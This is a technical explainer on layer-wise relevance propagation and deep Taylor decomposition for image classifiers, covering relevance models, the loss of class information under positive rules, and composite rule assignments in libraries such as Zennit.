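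The zB-rule also spread relevance over more pixels than the nearest-root expansion did. This may partly be because of how it treats black pixels. A black pixel has the minimum value, so it gets no relevance from a neuron that gives it a positive weight. But if the weight is negative, the rule compares the pixel with white and counts its being black as support. For a given neuron, a black pixel with a negative weight gets as much relevance as a white pixel with a positive weight of the same size. The empty space around and inside a digit can therefore receive relevance.

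A supplementary comparison applied LRP-ε and LRP-αβ to the same task. These rules sometimes left relevance on the distractor or gave negative relevance to black areas, and LRP-α2β1 produced much negative relevance. The image coding probably contributed to the negative values in black areas. LRP-ε measures each pixel from zero, which is dark grey on this scale, so a black pixel with a positive weight counts as evidence against the digit.

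Across these digit networks and two large image classifiers, the deep Taylor rules gave heatmaps of more uniform quality, while the best settings for the older rules varied from one network to the next. But the older rules gave sharper heatmaps and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues could not explain this advantage and left it to future work. One possible cause is that the deep Taylor rules send only non-negative messages, so relevance that reaches an unimportant pixel from one neuron can never cancel against a negative message from another.

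## Carrying the rules through many layers

In the network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, which makes the last step of the backward pass easy. Deeper networks lose this property just below the top. Suppose that two neurons with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ feed an output neuron through weights of 1 and −1. The z⁺-rule sends all of the output's relevance to the first neuron, so

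$$R_1 = \max(0, a_1 - a_2).$$

With $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$, the first neuron has a relevance $R_1$ of 1, half its activation. Both activations are ReLU functions of the layer below, so $R_1$ is one ReLU function nested inside another. It reaches zero when the first neuron switches off or when the second neuron becomes as active as the first. The algebra for a single neuron finds only the points where the first neuron switches off.

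A neuron's relevance generally depends on everything above it. Samek and colleagues point out that it is still a deterministic function of the activations one layer below, because those activations determine the rest of the forward pass and therefore the backward pass. This function could be expanded, but it includes a forward and a backward pass through the whole upper part of the network, so searching it for a root point would bring back the problems of expanding the entire network at once.

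Montavon and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the true relevance with a relevance model, a simple function of the lower-layer activations to which the known rules apply. They propose two such models, only one of which needs training.

### A trained relevance model

The trained model for a neuron's relevance $R_k$ is a small network with the same structure as the network with one hidden layer. It has units $m$ that detect features in the lower-layer activations, and it adds up their outputs:

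$$y_m = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j v_{jm} + u_m\Big), \qquad \hat{R}_k = \sum_m y_m.$$

The bias $u_m$ depends on the relevances $R_l$ that the backward pass has already computed in the layer above:

$$u_m = \min\Big(0, \sum_l R_l v_{lm} + d_m\Big).$$

Montavon and colleagues call this the min-max model. The bias is never positive, so it can only inhibit. In the digit task, for example, a curved stroke may belong to the target digit or to the distractor. If no relevant neuron higher up corresponds to the stroke, the bias can keep the unit that detects it inactive. A model that used only the lower-layer activations could not distinguish relevant strokes from irrelevant ones.

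Training adjusts $v_{jm}$, $v_{lm}$ and $d_m$ to minimise the average squared error $(\hat{R}_k - R_k)^2$ over the data. The backward pass can then treat the model like the original small network. Each unit receives relevance equal to its output $y_m$ and redistributes it by the w²-rule, the z⁺-rule or the zB-rule, with the learned weights $v_{jm}$ in place of the network's own weights.

The messages add up to the model's prediction $\hat{R}_k$ rather than the true $R_k$, so conservation is only as accurate as the model's fit. The rules also require a fixed bias, but $u_m$ depends on relevances that depend on the activations $a_j$. Montavon and colleagues consider this dependence weak and ignore it, which adds a second approximation.

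The main obstacle is that explaining a network this way would require training additional models for its neurons, when a large network may already have taken months to train. Training them is a non-convex problem, so two runs can give these models different weights and therefore produce different explanations of the same network.

### A relevance model without training

The training-free model starts from a layer in which a neuron $k$ pools several detection neurons, for instance by taking their sum or their maximum. Montavon and colleagues write this as a norm, $a_k = \|a\|_p$, where $p = 1$ gives the sum and an infinite $p$ the maximum. If the z⁺-rule has already explained the layer above, the relevance of the pooling neuron splits into three factors:

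$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j a_j\Big) \cdot \frac{\|a\|_p}{\|a\|_1} \cdot \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+ R_l}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}.$$

The sum of the activations is the output of the network with one hidden layer. The ratio of norms corrects for the type of pooling. For sum-pooling, it is always 1. For max-pooling over activations of 3 and 1, it is 3/4. It stays at 3/4 if both activations double, but falls to 3/5 if only the smaller one doubles. The remaining factor carries the information from the layers above.

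Montavon and colleagues treat the ratio and the information from above as constants, arguing that both depend only weakly on the individual $a_j$. This leaves a sum of ReLU neurons multiplied by a constant, so the earlier expansions apply again. The pooling neuron divides its relevance in proportion to the activations in its pool, and each detection neuron passes its share down using one of the rules.

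*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* gives this proportional split a Taylor interpretation only for sum-pooling layers, and it advises designers to prefer sum-pooling. For max-pooling, Samek and colleagues instead suggest a winner-take-all scheme, in which the most active neuron in the pool receives all the relevance.

The tutorial also states the central assumption in a simpler form, which later work adopted:

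$$R_k = a_k c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is positive and constant. Inserting the formula for $a_k$ gives

$$R_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} c_k + b_k c_k\Big),$$

which the tutorial calls a relevance neuron. It is the original neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by $c_k$. The scaling does not move the root points, since the weighted sum is zero in the same places as before. It multiplies the slope by $c_k$, and with it every message. The rules for a single neuron therefore carry over without any change to their formulas.

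The tutorial requires a positive $c_k$ because a negative one would reverse the signs inside the maximum. The z⁺-rule meets this requirement because it never produces negative relevance, but LRP-0 and LRP-γ do not meet it. Samek and colleagues write the constant outside the maximum, as $\max(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k) \cdot c_k$, so the expansion works for either sign.

### From one layer to the next

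The assumption must hold at each step of the backward pass. It holds exactly at the output, because the explained neuron's relevance equals its activation, which makes its constant 1.

For the next step, suppose that $R_k = a_k c_k$ holds for every neuron $k$ in some layer. Many rules replace the weight $w_{jk}$ by a modified weight $\rho(w_{jk})$, which is $w_{jk}$ itself for LRP-0 and LRP-ε, $w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+$ for LRP-γ and $w_{jk}^+$ for the z⁺-rule. Let $D_k$ be the denominator of the rule, $\sum_{j'} a_{j'} \rho(w_{j'k})$, plus $\varepsilon$ in the case of LRP-ε. Substituting $a_k c_k$ for $R_k$ gives

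$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})}{D_k}\, a_k c_k = a_j \underbrace{\sum_k \rho(w_{jk})\, \frac{a_k}{D_k}\, c_k}_{c_j}.$$

The activation $a_j$ does not depend on $k$, so it can be factored out of the sum, leaving $c_j$. The relevance in the lower layer is therefore again an activation times a factor. If $c_j$ is close to constant, neuron $j$ has its own relevance neuron, and the same step can be repeated one layer further down.

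The example neuron has inputs $(1, 2, 1)$, weights $(3, -1, 1)$ and no bias. Under the z⁺-rule, the denominator $D_k$ is 4, so $a_k/D_k$ is 0.5. With $c_k = 1$, the three inputs get factors $c_j$ of 1.5, 0 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the activations gives the same relevances as before, 1.5, 0 and 0.5. Under LRP-0, the factors are the weights, 3, −1 and 1.

### LRP-0 and the gradient

With LRP-0 and no biases, $D_k$ is the neuron's weighted sum, which equals $a_k$ whenever the neuron is active. The ratio $a_k/D_k$ is then 1, and the recursion becomes

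$$c_j = \sum_{k \text{ active}} w_{jk} c_k.$$

Inactive neurons drop out because they have no relevance to pass on. This is the chain rule for a ReLU network. The derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$ is the sum, over the active neurons above, of the weight $w_{jk}$ times the derivative with respect to $a_k$. Both recursions also start from 1 at the output, so at every layer

$$c_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

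At the inputs this gives $R_i = x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which is gradient×input. Biases do not change the result if the denominator includes them, since $D_k$ still equals $a_k$. Sixt and Landgraf trace the equivalence to Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) and prove a more general version.

The gradient is constant within a linear region, so under LRP-0 the factor $c_j$ is exactly constant there. LRP-0 therefore satisfies the assumption better than any other rule, yet its heatmaps are noisy, so an accurate relevance model is evidently not enough for a good heatmap. In the tutorial's experiment with a convolutional digit classifier, 38 percent of the relevance from gradient×input was negative, far more than the share of pixels that actually counted against the digit.

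### How constant the factor is under other rules

For LRP-γ and the z⁺-rule, $D_k$ differs from $a_k$, and their ratio changes with the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that the change is small because two nested sums dilute the influence of any one activation. The activation $a_j$ affects $c_j$ only through $a_k$ and $D_k$, each of which sums contributions from the whole lower layer, and $c_j$ then sums the results over all the neurons $k$. If each neuron has a thousand inputs of similar size, changing one barely changes either sum. The tutorial makes the same argument for the z⁺-rule.

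Changing the overall scale also leaves the ratio unchanged. If every activation in the lower layer doubles and there are no biases, both $a_k$ and $D_k$ double under LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z⁺-rule. LRP-ε is the exception because its stabiliser stays the same size.

The example neuron shows how much the rules can differ when there is little dilution. Raising its first activation from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 2 to 2.3, or by 15 percent. The table shows how this changes $a_k/D_k$, which multiplies $c_k$.

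| Rule | $a_k/D_k$ at $a_1 = 1$ | $a_k/D_k$ at $a_1 = 1.1$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2/2 = 1 | 2.3/2.3 = 1 | 0% |
| LRP-ε, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 2/2.5 = 0.8 | 2.3/2.8 = 0.821 | 2.7% |
| LRP-γ, $\gamma = 1$ | 2/6 = 0.333 | 2.3/6.6 = 0.348 | 4.5% |
| z⁺-rule | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2.3/4.3 = 0.535 | 7.0% |

The rules appear in the same order as in the earlier comparison of distances, where LRP-0 had the most distant reference point of the four and the z⁺-rule the nearest. So a rule with a nearer root can make the assumption needed to carry it to the next layer less accurate. This happens because of inhibition. LRP-0 counts positive and negative contributions in full, so its denominator follows the output exactly, while the z⁺-rule leaves negative contributions out of its denominator although they still affect the output. For example, raising the second activation by 10 percent lowers the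 output by 10 percent but leaves the z⁺-rule's denominator at 4, so the ratio also falls by 10 percent. If all the weights were positive, LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z⁺-rule would be identical and the ratio would never change.

An example with one neuron and three inputs doesn't show how much $c_j$ varies in a network. Real neurons have far more inputs, and the changes in different neurons $k$ may cancel in the sum for $c_j$. But $c_j$ also contains $c_k$, which varies for the same reasons, so variation could build up over many layers. The dilution argument also covers only one activation at a time, whereas a change in the input image usually changes many activations together. Only measurements in trained networks could show how large the variation is, and both the tutorial and Samek and colleagues base the induction on the argument alone.

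### What a constant would require

Sixt and Landgraf object that no single constant can be valid for all inputs. A different input can produce a completely different output, and the size of a neuron's relevance then changes even if its activation does not. They accept that $c_k$ could be approximately constant near a given input if the root point stays in the same linear region, but they note that the derivation does not guarantee this.

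Their condition is easy to break, as the example neuron shows. Suppose its first input is itself a ReLU neuron in a hidden layer. To expand that neuron's relevance, the theory moves to a root point where its activation $a_1$ is zero. Keep the other two activations fixed, for simplicity, and lower $a_1$ from 1. Under the z⁺-rule, with $c_k = 1$, the factor is

$$c_1 = 3 \cdot \frac{3a_1 - 1}{3a_1 + 1}.$$

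The value of $c_1$ falls from 1.5 at the actual input to 1 at $a_1 = 2/3$ and to zero at $a_1 = 1/3$, where the neuron above switches off. The relevance model holds it constant at 1.5. Under LRP-0, $c_1$ stays at 3 until $a_1$ reaches $1/3$, then drops to zero because the path has left the linear region. Even a constant that is exact near the input is therefore wrong at the root point.

Even staying in the linear region, where the gradient is constant, would guarantee a constant factor only for LRP-0. Under the z⁺-rule, raising $a_1$ to 1.1 crosses no boundary but still changes the ratio by 7 percent.

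Treating $c_j$ as constant when it isn't has a limited effect on the messages. At a root point where $a_j = 0$, the slope of $a_j c_j$ is the slope of $a_j$ times the value of $c_j$ at that point, as long as $c_j$ varies smoothly there. An exact expansion would therefore divide a neuron's relevance in the same proportions as the rule does, but would scale all the messages by $c_j$ at the root point instead of at the actual input. In the example, all the messages would be zero. LRP uses the value at the actual input, so the messages add up to $R_j$ whether or not $c_j$ is constant.

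### The original choice of rules

The training-free theory originally required the z⁺-rule at every layer except the first, where the w²-rule or the zB-rule could replace it. This is because the three-factor formula in the derivation assumes that the layer above used the z⁺-rule, so each hidden layer must use it for the derivation to continue to the layer below.

Using the w²-rule in a hidden layer, for example, would invalidate the layer-by-layer derivation. The rule can give nonzero relevance to an inactive neuron ($a_j = 0$), and no value of $c_j$ could then satisfy $R_j = a_j c_j$. The rule can be used in the first layer because the backward pass ends at the inputs, so their relevance needs no model.

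The composites in use today did not come from this theory, which gave no reason to use LRP-0 near the output or LRP-ε in the middle of the network. The tutorial still recommended the original rules as the default, and suggested LRP-α2β1 throughout the hidden layers if the heatmaps were too diffuse or had to show negative relevance.

Samek and colleagues later made the induction argument for LRP-γ and extended it to LRP-0 and LRP-ε. Each step needs only the product $a_k c_k$ from the layer above and a rule whose messages contain $a_j$, so different layers can use different rules. The argument permits the usual composites and, equally, the same rules in reverse order.

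### Tests on digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues first tested both relevance models on a deeper version of their digit detector. The network summed 400 detection neurons in groups of four to give 100 features. These fed into another 400 detection neurons, whose sum was the output. The researchers applied the z⁺-rule to the top part of the network and used the results as the true relevances for training the min-max model. They then used the zB-rule to propagate the relevance of the 100 features down to the pixels.

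With the added depth, sensitivity analysis and the nearest-root expansion of the whole network gave noisy, incomplete heatmaps. Both versions of deep Taylor decomposition, min-max and training-free, gave complete heatmaps much like those for the shallower network. The training-free model fully conserved relevance and the min-max model nearly did. The nearest-root expansion again lost relevance.

Full conservation is not evidence that $c_k$ is constant, because the messages of the z⁺-rule and the zB-rule add up correctly for any $c_k$. The similarity between the two models' heatmaps is better evidence. The min-max model learns its own weights and does not use the product $a_k c_k$, so an error specific to the training-free model should have made the heatmaps differ. But Montavon and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, and the network had only one hidden stage where the two models could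 differ.

The training-free model was then applied to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two classifiers trained on photographs from the ImageNet competition. Searching for root points in networks of this size took too much computation to include as a comparison. The model used the zB-rule for the first convolutional layer and the z⁺-rule for all the convolutional and fully connected layers above it.

Neither network was designed for the theory, so Montavon and colleagues had to make two adjustments. One was to treat positive biases as extra neurons, as described earlier. For the z⁺-rule this gives

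$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+ + \max(0, b_k)} R_k.$$

The share that goes to the bias never reaches a pixel, so the heatmap adds up to less than the class score.

The networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations. The backward pass passed relevance through these layers unchanged. In the relevance model, this treats each activation's scaling factor as another constant within $c_k$, although the factor depends on other activations. The tutorial later described extending deep Taylor decomposition to such layers as an open question.

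Montavon and colleagues took their test images from two public photo collections. Deep Taylor decomposition produced heatmaps that covered whole objects, while sensitivity analysis concentrated on a few pixels. Its heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above some matchsticks, the wheels of a motorcycle and both frogs in a picture of two. They mostly left out distracting structure such as the grass behind the motorcycle. The method did less well on sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background.

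The two networks gave similar heatmaps, although GoogLeNet, the more accurate classifier, placed more relevance on the important parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that the method does not depend on the architecture. The heatmaps would also be similar if they mainly followed conspicuous shapes in the image, whichever class the network was scoring. Computing heatmaps for a second class on the same photograph would help distinguish these possibilities.

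## Why the rule changes from the top of the network to the bottom

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) compares two heatmaps for the same photograph, one explaining VGG-16's score for "Persian cat" and the other its score for "King Charles Spaniel". Both use the z⁺-rule throughout the network, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was only 0.000371, so a viewer could not tell from one map which animal it was meant to explain.

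Deep Taylor decomposition originally required the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer. The rule fails this simple check, which is a strong reason not to use it at every depth.

### How positive rules lose the class

For a given image, the z⁺-rule multiplies the relevances of each layer by a matrix. Its entry

$$M_{jk} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}$$

is the share of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to neuron $j$. No entry is negative, and without biases each column sums to 1. The backward pass through $L$ layers is then a product of matrices:

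$$R^{(0)} = M_1 M_2 \cdots M_L\, R^{(L)}.$$

The matrices depend on the image and the weights but not on the class. Choosing a different class changes only the starting vector $R^{(L)}$, which has the score of that class in one position and zeros everywhere else.

Take a network with two neurons per layer, in which each neuron sends 60 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40 percent to the other one:

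$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For one class, all the relevance starts on the first neuron. For the other, it starts on the second.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

The gap between the two neurons shrinks to a fifth of its size at each layer, so after three layers, explanations that began at opposite starting points are almost the same.

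The same thing happens in larger networks because each column of $M_1 M_2$ is a weighted average of the columns of $M_1$. Each additional layer averages the columns again, which cannot move them further apart. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as the edges of a cone that narrows with each multiplication. They prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of a single vector $c$. The theorem requires the matrices in the sequence to approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles.

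Since the columns of the product must also sum to 1, they all become equal to $c$, and the explanation reduces to

$$R^{(0)} = f(x)\, c.$$

The class now affects only the heatmap's overall scale, which is lost when the heatmap is normalised for display. The vector $c$ still depends on the activations, so different images get different heatmaps. A heatmap can therefore follow the outline of a shark or a motorcycle convincingly but contain almost no information about the class.

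A real network has a limited number of layers, and their matrices do not approach any limit, so the theorem does not establish how much information about the class survives in VGG-16. To measure this, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevances at the last layer with random vectors and passed them down through the network. At every layer they computed the cosine similarity between two of these vectors, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. For convolutional layers they compared the vectors separately at each image location. They used 200 ImageNet images with five random vectors for each, which gave 1,000 paths per method.

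The z⁺-rule was among the fastest methods to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. LRP-0 did not converge. In a separate check, the researchers made two heatmaps for each image, one explaining the correct class and one explaining a randomly chosen class. The structural similarity between the two was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others.

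LRP-α2β1 also converged, even though it allows some negative relevance. On ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with residual connections, LRP-α5β4 also converged to a considerable extent. Larger values of α and β prevented convergence but made the heatmaps noisy.

Changing the shares in the two-neuron example shows where this noise can come from. Suppose each neuron sends 1.5 times its relevance to the neuron directly below and −0.5 times to the other. The shares still sum to 1, but the vector (1, 0) becomes (1.5, −0.5), then (2.5, −1.5), and after three layers (4.5, −3.5). The second class ends at (−3.5, 4.5), so the two classes are still easy to tell apart. But the difference between the two neurons' relevance doubles at each layer, and any small irrelevant difference between them would grow just as quickly.

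Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a deep network, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange heatmap. The usual test images also show only one kind of object, so a map that highlights the conspicuous object looks right for the predicted class. In some applications the loss may not matter much. For example, they argue that local, low-level features are sufficient for brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

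### The standard composite

Practitioners were combining rules before Sixt and colleagues published this analysis. Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues used an early composite in *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017). They trained four kinds of network, including VGG-16, to estimate people's age and gender from photographs, and used LRP to see which parts of the face each network relied on.

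The paper applies LRP-ε with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to the fully connected layers because this rule represents their linear mappings faithfully. It applies LRP-α2β1 to the convolutional layers (written as $\beta = -1$ in the paper, which uses the opposite sign convention). The paper justifies this second choice on the grounds that ReLU activations in these layers filter out weak signals, but that explains little about why excitation and inhibition should be treated separately.

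In some of the lowest layers, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, a method now known as the flat rule. They did this because the filters at the bottom of the four networks ranged from 2 to 11 pixels wide, and equal division gave the heatmaps a comparable resolution. The resulting maps showed that the networks recognised women mainly by the hairline and eyes and men by the lower half of the face. The researchers used this combination of rules to compare networks and did not test it against other ways of assigning rules to layers.

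The assignment of rules to layers that became standard comes from an overview chapter that LRP's developers published in 2019. It uses LRP-0 in the upper layers, LRP-ε in the middle layers, LRP-γ in the lower layers, and a special rule at the input. In VGG-16, LRP-0 applies to the fully connected layers, LRP-ε to the upper convolutions, LRP-γ or the z⁺-rule to the lower convolutions, and the zB-rule to the pixels.

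The support for each of these choices comes partly from the Taylor theory, which concerns the distance between the reference point and the actual activations, and partly from observations of how trained networks represent images at different depths. The theory and the observations do not always support the same rule.

### Near the output

VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons in each of its two hidden fully connected layers and distinguishes 1,000 classes when trained on ImageNet. That is about four neurons per class in each layer, so many neurons probably respond to features that several classes share. Images of two similar animals may activate much the same neurons, and the signs and sizes of the weights leading to the output then have to separate the two classes.

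In a simple example, three neurons respond to fur, a cat's face and floppy ears, with activations of 4, 2 and 1. Their weights are (1, 2, −1) for the class "cat" and (1, −1, 2) for the class "dog", so the scores are 7 for "cat" and 4 for "dog".

| Rule | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, 4, −1 | 4, −2, 2 | 0.21 |
| z⁺-rule | 3.5, 3.5, 0 | 2.67, 0, 1.33 | 0.63 |

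Under LRP-0, the cat's face counts as evidence for one class and against the other. The z⁺-rule drops the evidence against, so the two explanations become more alike after a single layer. The layers below can only pass on the differences that remain.

The Taylor theory supports LRP-0 less directly. Samek and colleagues argue that the rule's reference point, the origin, is distant and therefore likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation, so they reserve LRP-0 for simple functions such as the very top layers of a convolutional network. This argument makes LRP-0 acceptable near the output but gives no reason to prefer it there. If distance to the reference point were the only criterion, the z⁺-rule would be the better choice in these layers too, because its reference point is nearer.

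LRP-0 is safest at the top of the network because it follows the gradient, and using it in only the top three layers means the explanation depends on the gradient of only a three-layer network. In the random networks that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs would be 1/8 after three layers and 1/65,536 after sixteen. A trained VGG-16 will not match these numbers exactly, but much less noise can build up in three layers than in sixteen.

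The main reason to use LRP-0 at the top is therefore the need to separate classes. The Taylor argument is a reason not to use it too far down the network.

### In the middle

Convolutional layers reuse the same weights at every location of the image, and a deep network stacks many of them, so small responses that have little to do with the class can appear in many places. LRP-0 passes relevance through all these responses. LRP-ε reduces this effect because its stabiliser absorbs a larger proportion of the relevance from neurons with small outputs. Samek and colleagues describe the result as sparser and report that the rule works well in fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions.

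They also explain the stabiliser in Taylor terms, as moving the reference point closer to the data. But the size of this move depends on the neuron's output $a_k$. The reference point lies a fraction $\varepsilon/(a_k + \varepsilon)$ of the way from the origin to the input. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, as in the age and gender networks, a neuron with an output of 1 has a reference point only 1 percent of the way there. To cover half the distance, $\varepsilon$ would have to be as large as the output, and the neuron would then lose half its relevance.

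For strongly active neurons, LRP-ε has almost the same distant reference point as LRP-0. The reference point moves substantially only for weakly active neurons, and the rule removes most of their relevance. The reason to use LRP-ε is therefore that it filters out weak signals, and the Taylor argument is the same reason in geometric terms.

The stabiliser reduces weak but genuine evidence along with noise. A neuron whose large contributions nearly cancel loses the same share of its relevance as a neuron with one small contribution and the same output. The value of $\varepsilon$ also has to suit the size of the activations, for example by being set to a fraction of the standard deviation of a layer's weighted sums.

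LRP-ε has an advantage over the z⁺-rule at this depth because it keeps the signs of the contributions. An input that lowered a neuron's output receives relevance of the opposite sign from one that raised it, so the rank-one theorem does not apply and the class can still affect where relevance goes.

### In the lower convolutions

A neuron close to the image takes input from only a few pixels and often responds to differences between them. An edge detector, for instance, may give positive weights to pixels on one side of the edge and negative weights to those on the other. Samek and colleagues argue that after so many nonlinear layers it can be hard to identify each pixel's positive or negative effect, and that it is more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels. They do this by favouring positive contributions.

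Suppose a neuron in a lower layer has a relevance of 2 and four inputs that contribute 5, −4, 4 and −3. The rules divide its relevance as follows:

| Rule | Relevance of the four inputs | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5, −4, 4, −3 | 16 |
| LRP-γ, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.82, −0.73, 1.45, −0.55 | 4.55 |
| z⁺-rule | 1.11, 0, 0.89, 0 | 2 |

Each row adds up to 2, so the group as a whole receives the same relevance under all three rules. LRP-0 gives the group large values with alternating signs, which are hard to read in a heatmap. LRP-γ keeps the signs but makes the values much smaller, and the z⁺-rule removes the negative values.

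Conservation also limits how much a poor choice of rule in the lowest layers can distort the heatmap. In VGG-16, a neuron in the second convolutional layer depends on a 5 by 5 pixel patch of a 224 by 224 image. Apart from the effect of biases, every conservative rule distributes the same total relevance from that neuron over the patch. Changing the rules in the two lowest layers can therefore rearrange relevance within such patches, but it cannot move relevance from a dog on the left of the image to a cat on the right. A neuron in a fully connected layer depends on the entire image, so a poor choice of rule there can affect every part of the heatmap.

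The Taylor theory also supports using LRP-γ here. The rule's reference point lies where the neuron just switches off and is relatively close to the data, which Samek and colleagues say puts the explanation in better context. Neither argument determines the value of $\gamma$. In the example neuron from the derivation of the rules, the nearest root in the LRP-γ family was that of the z⁺-rule, so distance alone would favour making $\gamma$ as large as possible, but the need to preserve some information about the class favours a smaller value. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, 2026) found that explanations became less faithful to the network when $\gamma$ was too low.

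Part of the argument for treating pixels as a group is that it makes heatmaps easier to read. But a negative value on a single pixel may correctly describe its contribution to a neuron, even if it makes the heatmap confusing. The z⁺-rule is therefore unsuitable for finding which pixels inhibit an edge detector, even if its heatmaps are clear.

### At the pixels

The recommendation for the first layer comes almost entirely from the Taylor theory. LRP-γ assumes that its inputs cannot be negative, but image classifiers usually subtract an average colour from the pixels, which makes many values negative. A pixel with a value of −1 and a weight of 2 contributes −2 to a neuron. With $\gamma = 1$, the rule doubles the weight because it is positive. This enlarges the negative contribution to −4, although the rule is meant to favour positive contributions.

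The zB-rule measures each pixel against its lowest and highest possible values. For inputs without limits, the w²-rule is used instead. To apply either rule, the user needs to know only the range of the inputs and doesn't have to judge how the heatmap looks.

Samek and colleagues also allow the flat rule for showing which areas of the image the neurons cover instead of the features within those areas. They list it as not derived from deep Taylor decomposition. The direction $v_j = 1/w_j$ would reproduce the rule for a neuron with no zero weights, but it moves a pixel further the closer its weight is to zero, so the reference value can lie far outside the range of possible colours.

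### Where composites still lose the class

Signed rules at the top delay the loss of class information but do not prevent it in the layers below. In the two-neuron example, one layer with shares of 1.5 and −0.5 above three layers with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a final explanation of (0.508, 0.492), compared with (0.504, 0.496) for the three positive layers alone.

Sixt and colleagues tested composites with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and either LRP-α1β0 or LRP-α2β1 in the convolutions. On VGG-16, the relevance vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to converge at the first convolution. When they replaced the network's weights with random ones, the heatmaps changed, which is an improvement over the z⁺-rule alone. But mostly whole regions became stronger or weaker, while the details within each region stayed the same.

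This pattern arises because a convolution passes relevance only to nearby locations. Two distant neurons therefore share no inputs, and their columns in the matrix are orthogonal, a case the rank-one theorem excludes. Relevance that reaches the left side of the last convolutional layer tends to stay on the left. The positive rules in the layers below erase the information about which features mattered at each location, but much less about which locations mattered. A VGG-16 heatmap can therefore highlight the cat for one class and the dog for another, even if it cannot show which details of the cat counted.

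On ResNet-50, the same composites did not solve the problem. This network averages each feature over the whole image before its only fully connected layer, so the gradient passed back through the average is identical at every location. The class determines how much each feature matters, and the locations differ only in their activations. The last convolutional layers also work on a grid of 7 by 7 locations. Three 3 by 3 convolutions in a row connect the centre of this grid to all of its edges, so relevance from different places soon mixes.

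These results complicate older advice on network design. The tutorial that recommended the z⁺-rule as a default also recommended using as few fully connected layers as accuracy allows, so that relevance stays connected to the predicted class on the way down. It also recommended training these layers with dropout, which switches off random neurons, to concentrate relevance on a small number of neurons that matter for the task.

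This advice is good for the z⁺-rule because every neuron in a fully connected layer can share inputs with every other, so the layer's matrices meet the conditions of the theorem and mix relevance quickly. With a composite, the fully connected layers use signed rules and no longer have this effect. In VGG-16, these layers allow the class to influence which locations receive relevance. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer and did worse, but it also differs from VGG-16 in depth and residual connections, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

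Another response is contrastive LRP, a method by Gu and colleagues that computes one heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, normalises both and takes the difference. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the two final explanations leaves (0.008, −0.008), which shows the class after rescaling. Sixt and colleagues object that the heatmaps still converge. The difference recovers the small amount of information about the class that has survived, and this amount shrinks as the number of positive layers grows.

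### Composites in software

Software libraries now offer composites as ready-made settings. Pahde (2023) defines a composite as a predefined assignment of rules to layers and lists several, including LRP-ε+, which uses LRP-α1β0 in convolutional layers and LRP-ε in fully connected ones. Another keeps LRP-ε in the fully connected layers but uses LRP-α2β1 in the convolutional layers, the combination that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on faces.

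The Python library Zennit has a similar preset called EpsilonPlusFlat, named after its rules in order from the output to the input. A second preset, EpsilonGammaBox, replaces the z⁺-rule with LRP-γ and the flat rule with the zB-rule. Users can adjust $\varepsilon$ and a separate stabiliser that prevents division by zero.

| Composite | Fully connected layers | Convolutional layers | Lowest layers |
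|---|---|---|---|
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | LRP-ε | LRP-α2β1 | flat rule |
| 2019 overview, on VGG-16 | LRP-0 | LRP-ε above, LRP-γ below | zB-rule |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | LRP-ε | z⁺-rule | flat rule |
| EpsilonGammaBox | LRP-ε | LRP-γ | zB-rule |

The presets mostly choose a rule by layer type, while the arguments for the standard composite concern depth. Type is easier to automate, since a program can identify a convolution but cannot determine where the "middle" of a network begins. In VGG-16 the two criteria largely agree because all the fully connected layers are at the top, but the presets drop the distinction between upper and lower convolutions. On ResNet-50, EpsilonPlusFlat uses a signed rule in only one layer and the z⁺-rule in nearly all the others. This is close to the arrangement that lost information about the class being explained in the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

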